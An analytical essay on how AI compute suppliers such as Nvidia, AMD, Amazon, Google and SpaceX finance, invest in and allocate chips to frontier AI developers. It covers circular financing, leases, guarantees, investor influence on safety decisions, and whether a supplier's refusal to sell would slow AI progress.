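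Nvidia's influence over allocation would weaken if the shortage ended, because a neocloud that could easily buy a server elsewhere would have less reason to accept Nvidia's conditions. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, but Faisal, writing at about the same time, says demand still exceeds supply. Both could be right if customers are competing for the newest racks while older ones go unsold.

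### When the seller does care who wins

Nvidia would prefer the winner to be a company that uses its chips. *Fallout from the Nvidia scandal may dampen the exuberance* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026) points out that Nvidia's annual filings list Google, Amazon and Microsoft as competitors. These companies are also some of its biggest customers. If Google DeepMind won the race using TPUs, Nvidia would get little of the winner's spending, and other developers might conclude that they could manage without Nvidia too. Amazon may soon be a more direct rival. Accept All's *Chips & compute* lists a November 2026 Bloomberg report that Amazon is preparing to sell its chips to other companies.

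Developers that rent from hyperscalers are also looking for alternatives. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would design its own accelerators with Broadcom, and Anthropic already uses both TPUs and Trainium. A credible alternative helps a developer negotiate with Nvidia even if it keeps buying mostly Nvidia chips. Because the cost of designing a chip is fixed, only very large buyers can justify it, and they are Nvidia's most important customers.

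A single dominant developer would be a problem for Nvidia even if it used only Nvidia's chips, because it could demand a discount in return for its enormous orders. If it negotiated Nvidia's prices down from about four times the cost of production to twice, Nvidia's gross profit on each chip would fall by two-thirds. The size of the discount would depend on the developer's alternatives and on how many of the chips Nvidia could sell to businesses and governments that aren't in the race.

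The Tullock model also assumes that losers pay in full. Suppose five equal rivals have each promised $160 billion, and the four losers go bankrupt after paying half. The sellers collect $480 billion instead of $800 billion, which is less than two solvent rivals together would have paid. A chip supplier that collects soon after delivery avoids most of this loss, but a cloud provider with a ten-year contract remains exposed to it, and so has good reason to care whether its own tenant loses.

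Some suppliers also own stakes in developers or build models of their own, which gives them a favorite for a different reason.

### What the customers want to build

Nvidia practices customer neutrality in the sense that its chips reach developers that disagree about how dangerous AI is and what it is for, but it is not indifferent to who its customers are. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, describes a rule requiring overseas cloud partners to meet a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* covers a report that Nvidia told cloud providers to lease its GPUs only to customers it had approved. Nvidia denied having paused the program, but that denial does not dispute the reported condition.

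These reported conditions protect Nvidia's market position and help it comply with export law. None of them concerns how carefully a developer tests its models. Critics can fairly say that a company able to ask for a cloud provider's customer list could also ask those customers about safety. Nvidia could reply that it can identify a customer with a form and some checking, but that judging whether the customer's models are safe takes expertise that even specialist evaluators are still developing.

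At least one supplier seems to have worried about a customer's product. According to The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about one of Anthropic's models before the US government acted. This probably refers to the government's intervention in June 2026, which took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days that month, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its main cloud providers, so it had unusually good access and a lot of money at stake. It evidently continued to do business with Anthropic afterwards.

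### Whether there is a race

In September 2026, investors had a chance to judge how a slowdown would affect compute suppliers. On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to catch up. One option he raises for discussion is a limit on training compute, according to *硅谷AI大厂踩刹车，英伟达和白宫先慌了* (2026), a Chinese commentary by AI坐标. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed him.

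Nvidia's shares closed 3.36% lower on Monday, cutting its market value by $176.6 billion. 第一财经's *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026) also reports falls of 4.4% for AMD, 4.77% for Broadcom and 7.25% for ASML. Yet shares in some of the largest chip buyers rose. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports morning gains of almost 2% for Alphabet, 1.6% for Microsoft and about 1.4% for Meta, while Amazon fell by about 1.6%.

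Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop building data centers and collect the returns on those they already had. Chip suppliers could not do the same, because their revenue depends on that expansion. A cloud provider with 100,000 accelerators orders 50,000 more if it expands by 50% in a year, but only 25,000 if it expands by 25%. Its own business grows in both cases, but in the second the chip supplier sells it half as many accelerators.

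One day of trading is weak evidence. Oil prices and bond yields were rising at the same time, and Nvidia's market value had already fallen by about 5% over the previous week. Those pressures might explain the fall in chip stocks, but they don't easily explain why Microsoft and Alphabet rose.

Investors also disagreed about whether slower progress would reduce spending. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, argued that other developers would use the time to catch up. That would make the competition closer and, if the Tullock model is right, increase orders. Billy Leung of Global X Management, quoted in 财联社's *AI领头羊”放慢节奏影响几何* (2026), expected spending on chips and power to continue while companies earned more from the models they already had. Events so far have fitted Leung's view better. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in November Nvidia raised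 its growth forecast for the fiscal year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%. Anthropic increased its compute commitments in the same month, although *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it had also delayed training.

The Tullock model shows why developers might want to slow down together but not alone. If the two equal rivals, which each spend $250 billion, both halve their spending, each saves $125 billion and still has a 50% chance of winning. If only one does so, its chance falls to a third, and it saves $125 billion but loses $167 billion of expected winnings. An agreement to slow down would hurt the seller, which would lose every dollar the developers saved.

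This arithmetic also explains why some people suspect the developers' motives. AI坐标 quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI chief, accusing them of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel. An agreement to slow down could save the developers a lot of money, but that doesn't make their safety concerns insincere. Nvidia's profit from the race isn't enough reason to dismiss its objections either.

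### What suppliers say about slowdowns and safety rules

Huang has opposed Amodei's views since at least June 2025, when he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI (Nolan, 2025). In an interview the next month, Amodei angrily denied trying to control the industry (Fortune, 2025).

The two men spoke on the same day in September 2026 at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference. Huang told the audience, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). According to *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (虎嗅网, 2026), Huang regards safety as an engineering problem. He argues that a developer that doesn't trust its system should fix it before releasing it, but that the whole industry shouldn't have to slow down. If a company does sell a faulty product, he expects the market and existing product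 liability law to punish it.

This is a reasonable position for many products. It puts the burden on the company that knows most about the fault, and it doesn't penalize a careful developer for a careless one's mistakes. It is less convincing for harms so large that no developer could pay for them. It also relies on each developer to delay on its own, when a developer that delays may lose customers to a rival.

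In mid-September, Huang told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. He had been less firm a few weeks earlier, when he said developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. He has also suggested that the alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks also serves as a sales pitch, according to Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*. That criticism could apply to Nvidia too, since 第一财经 reports that Huang expects cybersecurity to be one of AI's next big uses.

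Other suppliers took a different side. Parekh lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out compute, among those who supported Amodei's call. Microsoft had asked for rules on its own business before, proposing in May 2023 that the government license both the most capable models and the data centers used to run them.

The hyperscalers have been less welcoming to regulation in their lobbying. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Those on the companies' side argued that fifty sets of rules would be unworkable. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban from the bill. Huang made a similar argument against state rules that December and said a single federal standard would be wiser. Someone can object to state laws for this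 reason and still want a federal one, but Congress had no comprehensive AI safety law ready to replace them.

### A catastrophe would hurt the seller too

Any disaster that AI caused would hurt suppliers too. A serious one could lead governments to restrict large training runs, and the worst would kill everyone, including the suppliers and their customers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

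A supplier has only a weak financial reason to guard against this. Nvidia's net income of $65.3 billion in the October quarter was about 1.3% of its mid-September market value of $5.08 trillion. Shareholders who cared only about money would therefore accept up to a 1.3% chance of losing the whole company in return for one more quarter of that profit. Everyone else would bear the same risk and get almost none of the profit.

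Nvidia's executives presumably care about more than money, and Huang can care about preventing a catastrophe and still oppose a slowdown, because he thinks the risk is zero, at least until 2030. If Hubinger's estimate is closer to the truth, and slowing down reduced the risk by two percentage points, that would be worth about $100 billion to Nvidia's shareholders alone, which is more than the company earned in the October quarter.

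## When the seller is also an investor, lender or competitor

Most of the largest compute suppliers now have a financial interest in at least one developer, beyond what it pays them for compute. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. AMD has promised OpenAI shares in AMD. Amazon and Google fund Anthropic, which rents their machines, and SpaceX rents data centers to Anthropic while training rival models. These suppliers have reason to care which developer wins, but few of the deals give them a vote. Most of their influence comes from supplying money and machines that the developer needs.

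### Nvidia's shares in its customers

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). About half of that probably went to OpenAI, since Nvidia agreed in February to put $30 billion into the company's latest funding round. That investment replaced a September 2025 plan to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Nvidia also committed $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*).

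Nvidia's investment in xAI was more closely tied to chip sales. Press reports in October 2025 described a $20 billion financing in which Nvidia would invest up to $2 billion in a company that would buy Nvidia's chips and rent them to xAI. SpaceX has since bought xAI, so any xAI shares Nvidia held have presumably become SpaceX shares. Nvidia therefore appears to own part of three competing developers.

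Even if the companies Nvidia invested in had spent all $58.1 billion on its products, that would be only about a fifth of its revenue over the nine months. But the investments make Nvidia more vulnerable to a slump. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed", because a fall in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its shares in customers. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, says the company closely examines a customer's finances and plans before helping to pay for its data center.

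### A worked example of circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then spends money on the supplier's products. Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for new shares in a developer, and the developer spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, the chips cost $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia gets its $10 billion back, so the $10 billion stake costs it only what it spent making the chips. It also reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit.

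That is a bargain only if nobody else wanted the chips. If another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for them, Nvidia gave up a $7.5 billion profit and spent $2.5 billion to get its stake, so it paid the full price of $10 billion.

In practice, Nvidia can't be certain whether the chips would have sold. The expected cost of the stake is:

**$2.5 billion + $7.5 billion × the chance that the chips would have sold anyway**

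| Chance of selling the chips anyway | Cost of a $10 billion stake |
|---|---|
| 0% | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | $6.25 billion |
| 90% | $9.25 billion |
| 100% | $10 billion |

Through most of 2026 Nvidia could sell nearly everything it made, so it was probably paying close to full price for its shares in AI developers. Investing in a developer then added little to total sales, though it may have kept the developer from switching to Google's TPUs. In a glut, the same investment would cost Nvidia much less, but the shares would probably be worth much less too.

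Circular deals can also mislead outside investors, who may conclude from $10 billion of new revenue that customers can afford $10 billion of chips, when the customer paid with the supplier's money.

### AMD's shares for OpenAI

AMD's October 2025 deal with OpenAI works the other way round, by letting the customer buy a stake in the supplier. OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators over several years. In return, AMD gave it a warrant, which is the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each. Those shares equal about a tenth of the AMD shares that existed when the companies signed. OpenAI earns the right in portions as it installs the hardware, but AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

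The warrant is in effect a discount on the chips, and AMD deducts its estimated value from the revenue it reports. AMD's other shareholders pay for the discount, because each of them then owns a smaller part of the company. Unlike a price cut, the warrant gives OpenAI a reason to help AMD's software catch up with Nvidia's. AMD offered Meta a similar warrant in February 2026.

OpenAI could become one of AMD's largest shareholders if it keeps the shares it earns under this deal. The deal gives AMD no shares in OpenAI and no say over its models.

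### Cloud providers that fund their tenants

Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2025 and added $5 billion in April 2026. Anthropic expected Amazon to own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after its stock market listing in November (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). The listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), which would make Amazon's stake worth about $220 billion and Google's about $205 billion.

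Amazon's shares in Anthropic may matter more to it than Anthropic's payments for compute. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon at $110 billion over about ten years, or roughly $11 billion a year. A 10% rise in Anthropic's value would be worth twice that annual amount to Amazon. Google's incentives are more mixed, because it also gains when customers choose its own Gemini models over Anthropic's Claude.

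Amazon and Google have both promised Anthropic more money, with conditions. Amazon offers up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps that depend on compute milestones. Zinner describes these as milestones for Anthropic to meet. Cape Fear Advisors, drawing on Amazon's accounts in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes them as deliveries Amazon has to make, which would put much less pressure on Anthropic. Google offers up to $20 billion until December 2030 and can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Rijo puts Google's figure at $30 billion, perhaps because he includes its option to buy $10 billion of shares at the listing.

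Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. These were due to convert into shares, but that would have taken Amazon's ownership past a 12% limit. Amazon can waive the limit, which may explain why Anthropic expected Amazon's stake to reach 14.7%. Amazon can also recover the loans by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements.

Microsoft began funding OpenAI in 2019. After a restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Later funding rounds have presumably diluted that stake. Much of the money Microsoft invested had already come back to it. Cape Fear Advisors, using OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs that year went to Microsoft, more in one year than the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had promised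 to invest since 2019.

The cloud providers have also invested in rivals of the AI developers they favor. Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, and in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. These investments partly restore the providers' ability to profit whichever developer wins.

### Renting from a competitor

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX has grown since the two companies signed it in May 2026. The original price was $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026). Press articles still repeat that figure, but Anthropic's October filing replaced it. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic has now agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Either company can still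 leave on 90 days' notice, but cannot give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so the earliest exits are in April and at the end of May.

Musk says the short commitment was SpaceX's idea. It suits SpaceX because the company also trains its own models and can take the machines back if it needs them. In June, SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models.

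Losing these machines in the spring of 2027 would hurt Anthropic, because much of the capacity it has ordered elsewhere arrives later. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company expects to pay only $4.3 billion of its $213.8 billion in conditional or cancelable commitments by the end of September 2027.

SpaceX would also lose a lot of revenue if it ended the contract. One customer, identified by Bloomberg as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's $14.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter. A threat to end it is therefore credible only while SpaceX could quickly find another tenant or use the machines profitably itself. Anthropic is on course to pay SpaceX, a competitor, about $37 billion a year, and SpaceX can spend some of that money on training better models.

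### Leases that move the debt elsewhere

If a developer borrowed $35 billion to buy chips, the loan would appear on its balance sheet. Alternatively, investors can set up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle. The vehicle borrows the money, buys the chips and rents them to the developer.

Anthropic gets some of its TPUs this way. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, splits the planned borrowing into about $31 billion of senior notes and $4.5 billion of junior ones. The junior lenders would normally take the first losses if the chips were worth less than expected. Cape Fear Advisors puts Broadcom's guarantee at $29 billion. Broadcom calls the beneficiary only "a customer" in its regulatory filing but names Anthropic in its press release.

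Such deals only partly keep debt off a developer's books. Since 2019, American accounting rules have required large companies to record most leases longer than a year as liabilities. But a lease goes onto the balance sheet only when it begins, so a developer can sign for billions of dollars of future capacity and mention it only in the notes to its accounts. The liability also covers only the rent. If chips cost $35 billion and the rent repays $25 billion of that, the vehicle's lenders and Broadcom rely on the chips' resale value for the other $10 billion.

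Broadcom's $42 billion of rent financing covers a separate chip lease. Anthropic pays that rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a breach period. The interest is added to the debt, so $1 billion of rent paid this way would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years at the normal rate. Unlike the vehicle's borrowing, this is Anthropic's own debt.

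### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee helps OpenAI get a campus without borrowing the money to build it. SB Energy, a company backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own the Ohio site, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. According to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), if OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same rent and, if it can't find one, try to sell the site. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall. For example, if Nvidia had guaranteed that a building would be worth $10 billion and it sold for $6 billion, Nvidia would owe $4 billion.

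OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia for any such payment. That promise may not be worth much, since Nvidia would need it only after OpenAI had failed to pay its rent.

In exchange, Nvidia becomes the campus's exclusive chip supplier, according to *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales* (Hess, 2026). Dina reports that the exclusivity covers the first half of the site, with an option on the rest. Nvidia has also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026). Nvidia therefore gets more than a fee for taking on the risk, because it also keeps AMD and Broadcom from selling accelerators for a very large data center.

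### Why suppliers lend where banks won't

Suppliers can argue that these arrangements finance capacity no bank would fund alone. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion, and few banks would lend tens of billions of dollars to a company with those results.

A chip supplier can take more risk than a bank when it lends because of its profit margin. A bank that lends $10 billion for a year at 9% gets back at most $10.9 billion. If a default would cost it everything, it needs about a 92% chance of repayment to break even. A supplier that delivers $10 billion of chips on credit has spent only $2.5 billion making them, so it needs only a 25% chance of repayment to break even, even if it charges no interest. The supplier also knows more than a bank about what used accelerators are worth and who might want them.

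This advantage disappears in a shortage, for the same reason as in the circular financing example. If another customer would have paid cash, the supplier is risking the full $10 billion and should be as cautious as a bank.

The defense is also weaker for Anthropic than it was three years ago. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares in its listing, which would raise around $67 billion at the final price. A private placement was to raise another $26 billion, although $10 billion of that was from Google. A company that can raise so much from ordinary investors could pay for many more of its chips without its suppliers' help.

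Equipment makers have lost money this way before. In the late 1990s, Lucent and Nortel lent money to young telephone companies that bought their equipment. Many of those customers went bankrupt after 2000, and the manufacturers lost the loans and future orders.

In its December 2025 Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England warned that AI companies were relying more on borrowing and becoming more closely tied to one another, so a sharp fall in their share prices could also cause losses for lenders. The Bank warned about AI borrowing again in November 2026. The large cloud companies have been borrowing heavily through bonds to pay for data centers.

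The Ohio campus is an example of what the Bank means. If OpenAI stopped paying, SB Energy would lose its tenant, its lenders would ask Nvidia to cover the shortfall, and Nvidia's $30 billion of OpenAI shares would lose most of their value. Nvidia would probably also be selling fewer chips. The guarantee makes each data center easier to finance, but it also means one developer's failure would damage several other companies at once.

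### Votes, information and exclusivity

A shareholder with 14% of a company can usually vote for its directors and often gets a board seat, but Amazon and Google have given up most of that power at Anthropic. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its strategic business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes. The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The suppliers have no role in either arrangement, and their shares generally gain votes only when sold to an unrelated buyer.

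Shares are only one source of influence. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, describes others. The FTC had ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information on their deals. Staff found that the cloud providers had, to varying degrees, rights to share in revenue, to be consulted on some decisions, to exercise some control and to limit the developer's dealings with other providers. They also received confidential technical and business information. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud.

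FTC staff worried that such terms could make it harder for developers to change providers and for rivals to get compute and engineers. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. All five commissioners voted to let the staff publish the report, but two, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, disagreed with part of it. The report is about competition, so it contains little about safety. Many of the terms have since changed.

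Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in November 2024 that Google's partnership with Anthropic had not given it material influence over the company. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but did not control the company.

Exclusivity has weakened since then, at least among cloud providers. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider until January 2025, and in October 2025 it gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new compute contracts. Amazon remains Anthropic's "primary cloud provider and training partner", according to an Anthropic announcement republished by GIC, one of its investors. But Anthropic also buys compute from Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and Claude is available on the three largest clouds.

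Anthropic also depends on those cloud providers for customers. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their online marketplaces, according to EconoTimes. A provider could probably harm Anthropic more by dropping Claude than a shareholder with a few votes could.

### Whether a supplier has influenced safety decisions

There is no public evidence that a supplier has used its rights as a shareholder to make a developer test a model less or release it sooner. The two closest cases involve Microsoft and OpenAI, and Microsoft did not rely on its shares in either.

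Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. Microsoft could run the test because it already had access to the model. This is a clear case of an investor bypassing a safety check, although the test was small and the decision concerned Microsoft's own product.

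The second case had much larger consequences. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave. The board reinstated Altman, and most of its members left. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the dismissal was not over a specific disagreement about safety, so this wasn't a supplier overruling a safety decision. But OpenAI had designed its board to put the company's mission ahead of investors' interests, and Microsoft helped reverse the board's decision. Microsoft's offer was credible because it had the money, the computing capacity and a license to OpenAI's technology.

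Investors can also push for more caution, as Amazon's Andy Jassy reportedly did over one of Anthropic's models. Accepting Nvidia's money evidently didn't stop Anthropic from publicly disagreeing with Nvidia about slowing down. Outsiders would find private pressure much harder to detect.

The conditions on Google's funding could affect Anthropic even if Google asked for nothing. If Anthropic held back a model for six months of extra testing, its revenue would grow more slowly, and it might miss a revenue target, which would let Google defer its funding. The risk seems small for now, because Anthropic says it has exceeded these targets in the past and it has plenty of cash. But outsiders can't judge how long Anthropic could delay a model without missing a target, because it blacked out the revenue targets in the published contract.

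## Whether one supplier's refusal would change anything

When critics object to a sale, a supplier can reply that the developer would simply have bought its compute elsewhere. In full, the argument goes:

1. If we refuse, someone else will sell the developer the same amount.
2. So our refusal would change nothing.
3. So it isn't wrong for us to sell.

The defense that refusing to sell would change nothing depends on how much of the gap another seller would fill, which varies with market conditions. Even if another seller filled the whole order, the developer might have to wait or pay more. People who agree that a sale makes no difference can still disagree about whether it is wrong.

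### An order for 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 accelerators at $50,000 each, and the supplier turns down the $5 billion order.

If the supplier is sold out, it sends the chips to the next buyer in the queue, so the developer gets less compute but the world's total stays the same. The supplier loses almost nothing by refusing, because it still gets its $5 billion. Whether the refusal does any good depends on the next buyer, which might be a bank trying to detect fraud or a rival developer with a worse safety record. Frontier developers use well under half of the world's AI compute, so most of the chips would go to other buyers if the supplier divided them in proportion to existing use. But frontier developers would probably get more than a proportional share, since they are among the buyers most eager to expand.

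If a rival supplier has chips to spare, the developer will buy from it instead. Suppose a supplier refuses a $5 billion order, and a rival fills it for 10% more and delivers three months later. The developer pays an extra $500 million, loses 5% of the chips' five-year life, and may have to adapt its software. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, the supplier that refused gives up $3.75 billion of gross profit and delays the developer by only three months.

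If every supplier refuses to sell to a developer, it gets no new chips. If they refuse all frontier developers, less compute is available for frontier AI, and the world's total also falls if nobody else wants the chips. TSMC could have a similar effect alone, because nearly every accelerator designer depends on it. But TSMC sells to Nvidia and Broadcom, and can't easily tell which developer will use a particular chip. It could more easily make fewer accelerators for everyone, which would also hurt other buyers, such as banks. Samsung or Intel might eventually take some of the orders, but designers would first have to adapt their chips to a different manufacturing process.

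A supplier could also cut its production instead of finding another buyer. Prices would then rise, other sellers would produce more, and some customers would buy less. For a supplier that is a small part of the market, textbook supply and demand gives:

**fall in total = chips withheld × d/(d + s)**

Here s is the percentage by which other sellers raise output when the price rises by 1%, and d is the percentage by which buyers cut their orders. With s = 3 and d = 1, withholding 100,000 chips reduces total sales by 25,000. If the other factories are nearly full and s is only 0.2, the reduction is about 83,000. So in a shortage, other sellers can't easily make up the lost output when a supplier stops producing. If the supplier only turns away one customer, it can easily sell those chips to another.

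### What was scarce in 2026

Compute was scarce for most of 2026. In May, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens, the word fragments that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Nvidia was selling nearly everything it made, and Anthropic was paying well above its long-term rates for compute it could get quickly. AMD and Google could not have rapidly filled a large order that Nvidia refused, because they needed the same scarce memory and TSMC packaging lines. So the claim that another supplier would have sold the same amount was weak for new chips, at least in the short run.

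But a developer doesn't need new chips if it can rent machines that already exist. Anthropic got a great deal of capacity this way from SpaceX. A chip supplier that refused to sell to a developer would also have to stop its cloud customers from renting to that developer. Otherwise, its refusal would mainly change whose data center the developer used.

Older servers reportedly began to go unsold in late November, so from then on, a customer refused them by one cloud provider could probably have rented them from another. The newest servers would have been harder to find elsewhere.

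Electricity was another limit. In late 2025 Satya Nadella said Microsoft had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. A customer in that position could lose a chip order and not need the chips for months. But a developer that has power and no chips will fill its site with whatever it can buy. At the Ohio campus's rate of about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, 100,000 accelerators need 280 megawatts. If a rival's chips perform 20% fewer operations per watt, the same site gives the developer as much computing power as 80,000 of the original chips.

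An order of this size also matters less than it used to. Colossus 1, which xAI opened in August 2024 with about 100,000 GPUs, was the largest data center of its time. Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months. At that rate, the largest site in December 2026 would be about 16 times as powerful as Colossus 1 was when it opened.

### How much compute matters to progress

Even a refusal that leaves a developer with less compute will do little if the developer can make up for it with better methods. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some reason to think developers can in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best available. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. According to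 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any single training run.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small by 2026 standards. It would take about two weeks on 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. A developer that could get only 10,000 would need less than five months. So a supplier that tried to prevent a particular model by refusing to provide the chips to train it would probably fail.

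Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers use it to test ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. These uses can make a model much more capable without a bigger initial training run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140, although the two were almost equally good at predicting text before reinforcement learning. A refusal that reduced a developer's compute for several years could therefore slow the developer's research even if it never stopped a training run.

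Anthropic's figures may not hold for other developers. Co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company doesn't know how much compute others use but believes it trains more efficiently than they do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figures also apply only to "most" Claude models, and the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest ones could have used more compute.

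Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide an estimate from outside Anthropic, covering many developers. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best predict the scores:

**score = σ(α(C − D))**

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and α measures how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With every model on one scale, Ho and colleagues could estimate that the compute needed for a given capability was falling by a factor of about six each year.

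If that continues, a developer that loses a share f of its compute can reach the same capability after a delay of:

**12 × ln(1/(1 − f))/ln 6 months**

| Share of compute withheld | Delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 months |
| 25% | 1.9 months |
| 50% | 4.6 months |
| 90% | 15.4 months |

The table assumes that algorithms improve just as fast when researchers have fewer chips, which is doubtful. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, halving the compute would slow progress by 27%. Efficiency would then improve about 3.7-fold a year, and after one year the developer would be almost eight months behind where it would otherwise have been. The gap would keep growing as long as the developer had half the compute.

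METR, a group that evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after allowing for the extra compute Anthropic would have bought to keep its faster researchers busy. That makes limits on research compute look more effective, but his result depends on his assumption about how Anthropic expanded its research compute.

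Other evidence suggests that many useful algorithmic ideas can be developed with few chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Half could have been developed on eight H100s, but the compute used to develop the more demanding ones doubled each year. A developer short of chips can also copy what others publish, so its algorithms needn't improve as slowly as Tadepalli's model implies.

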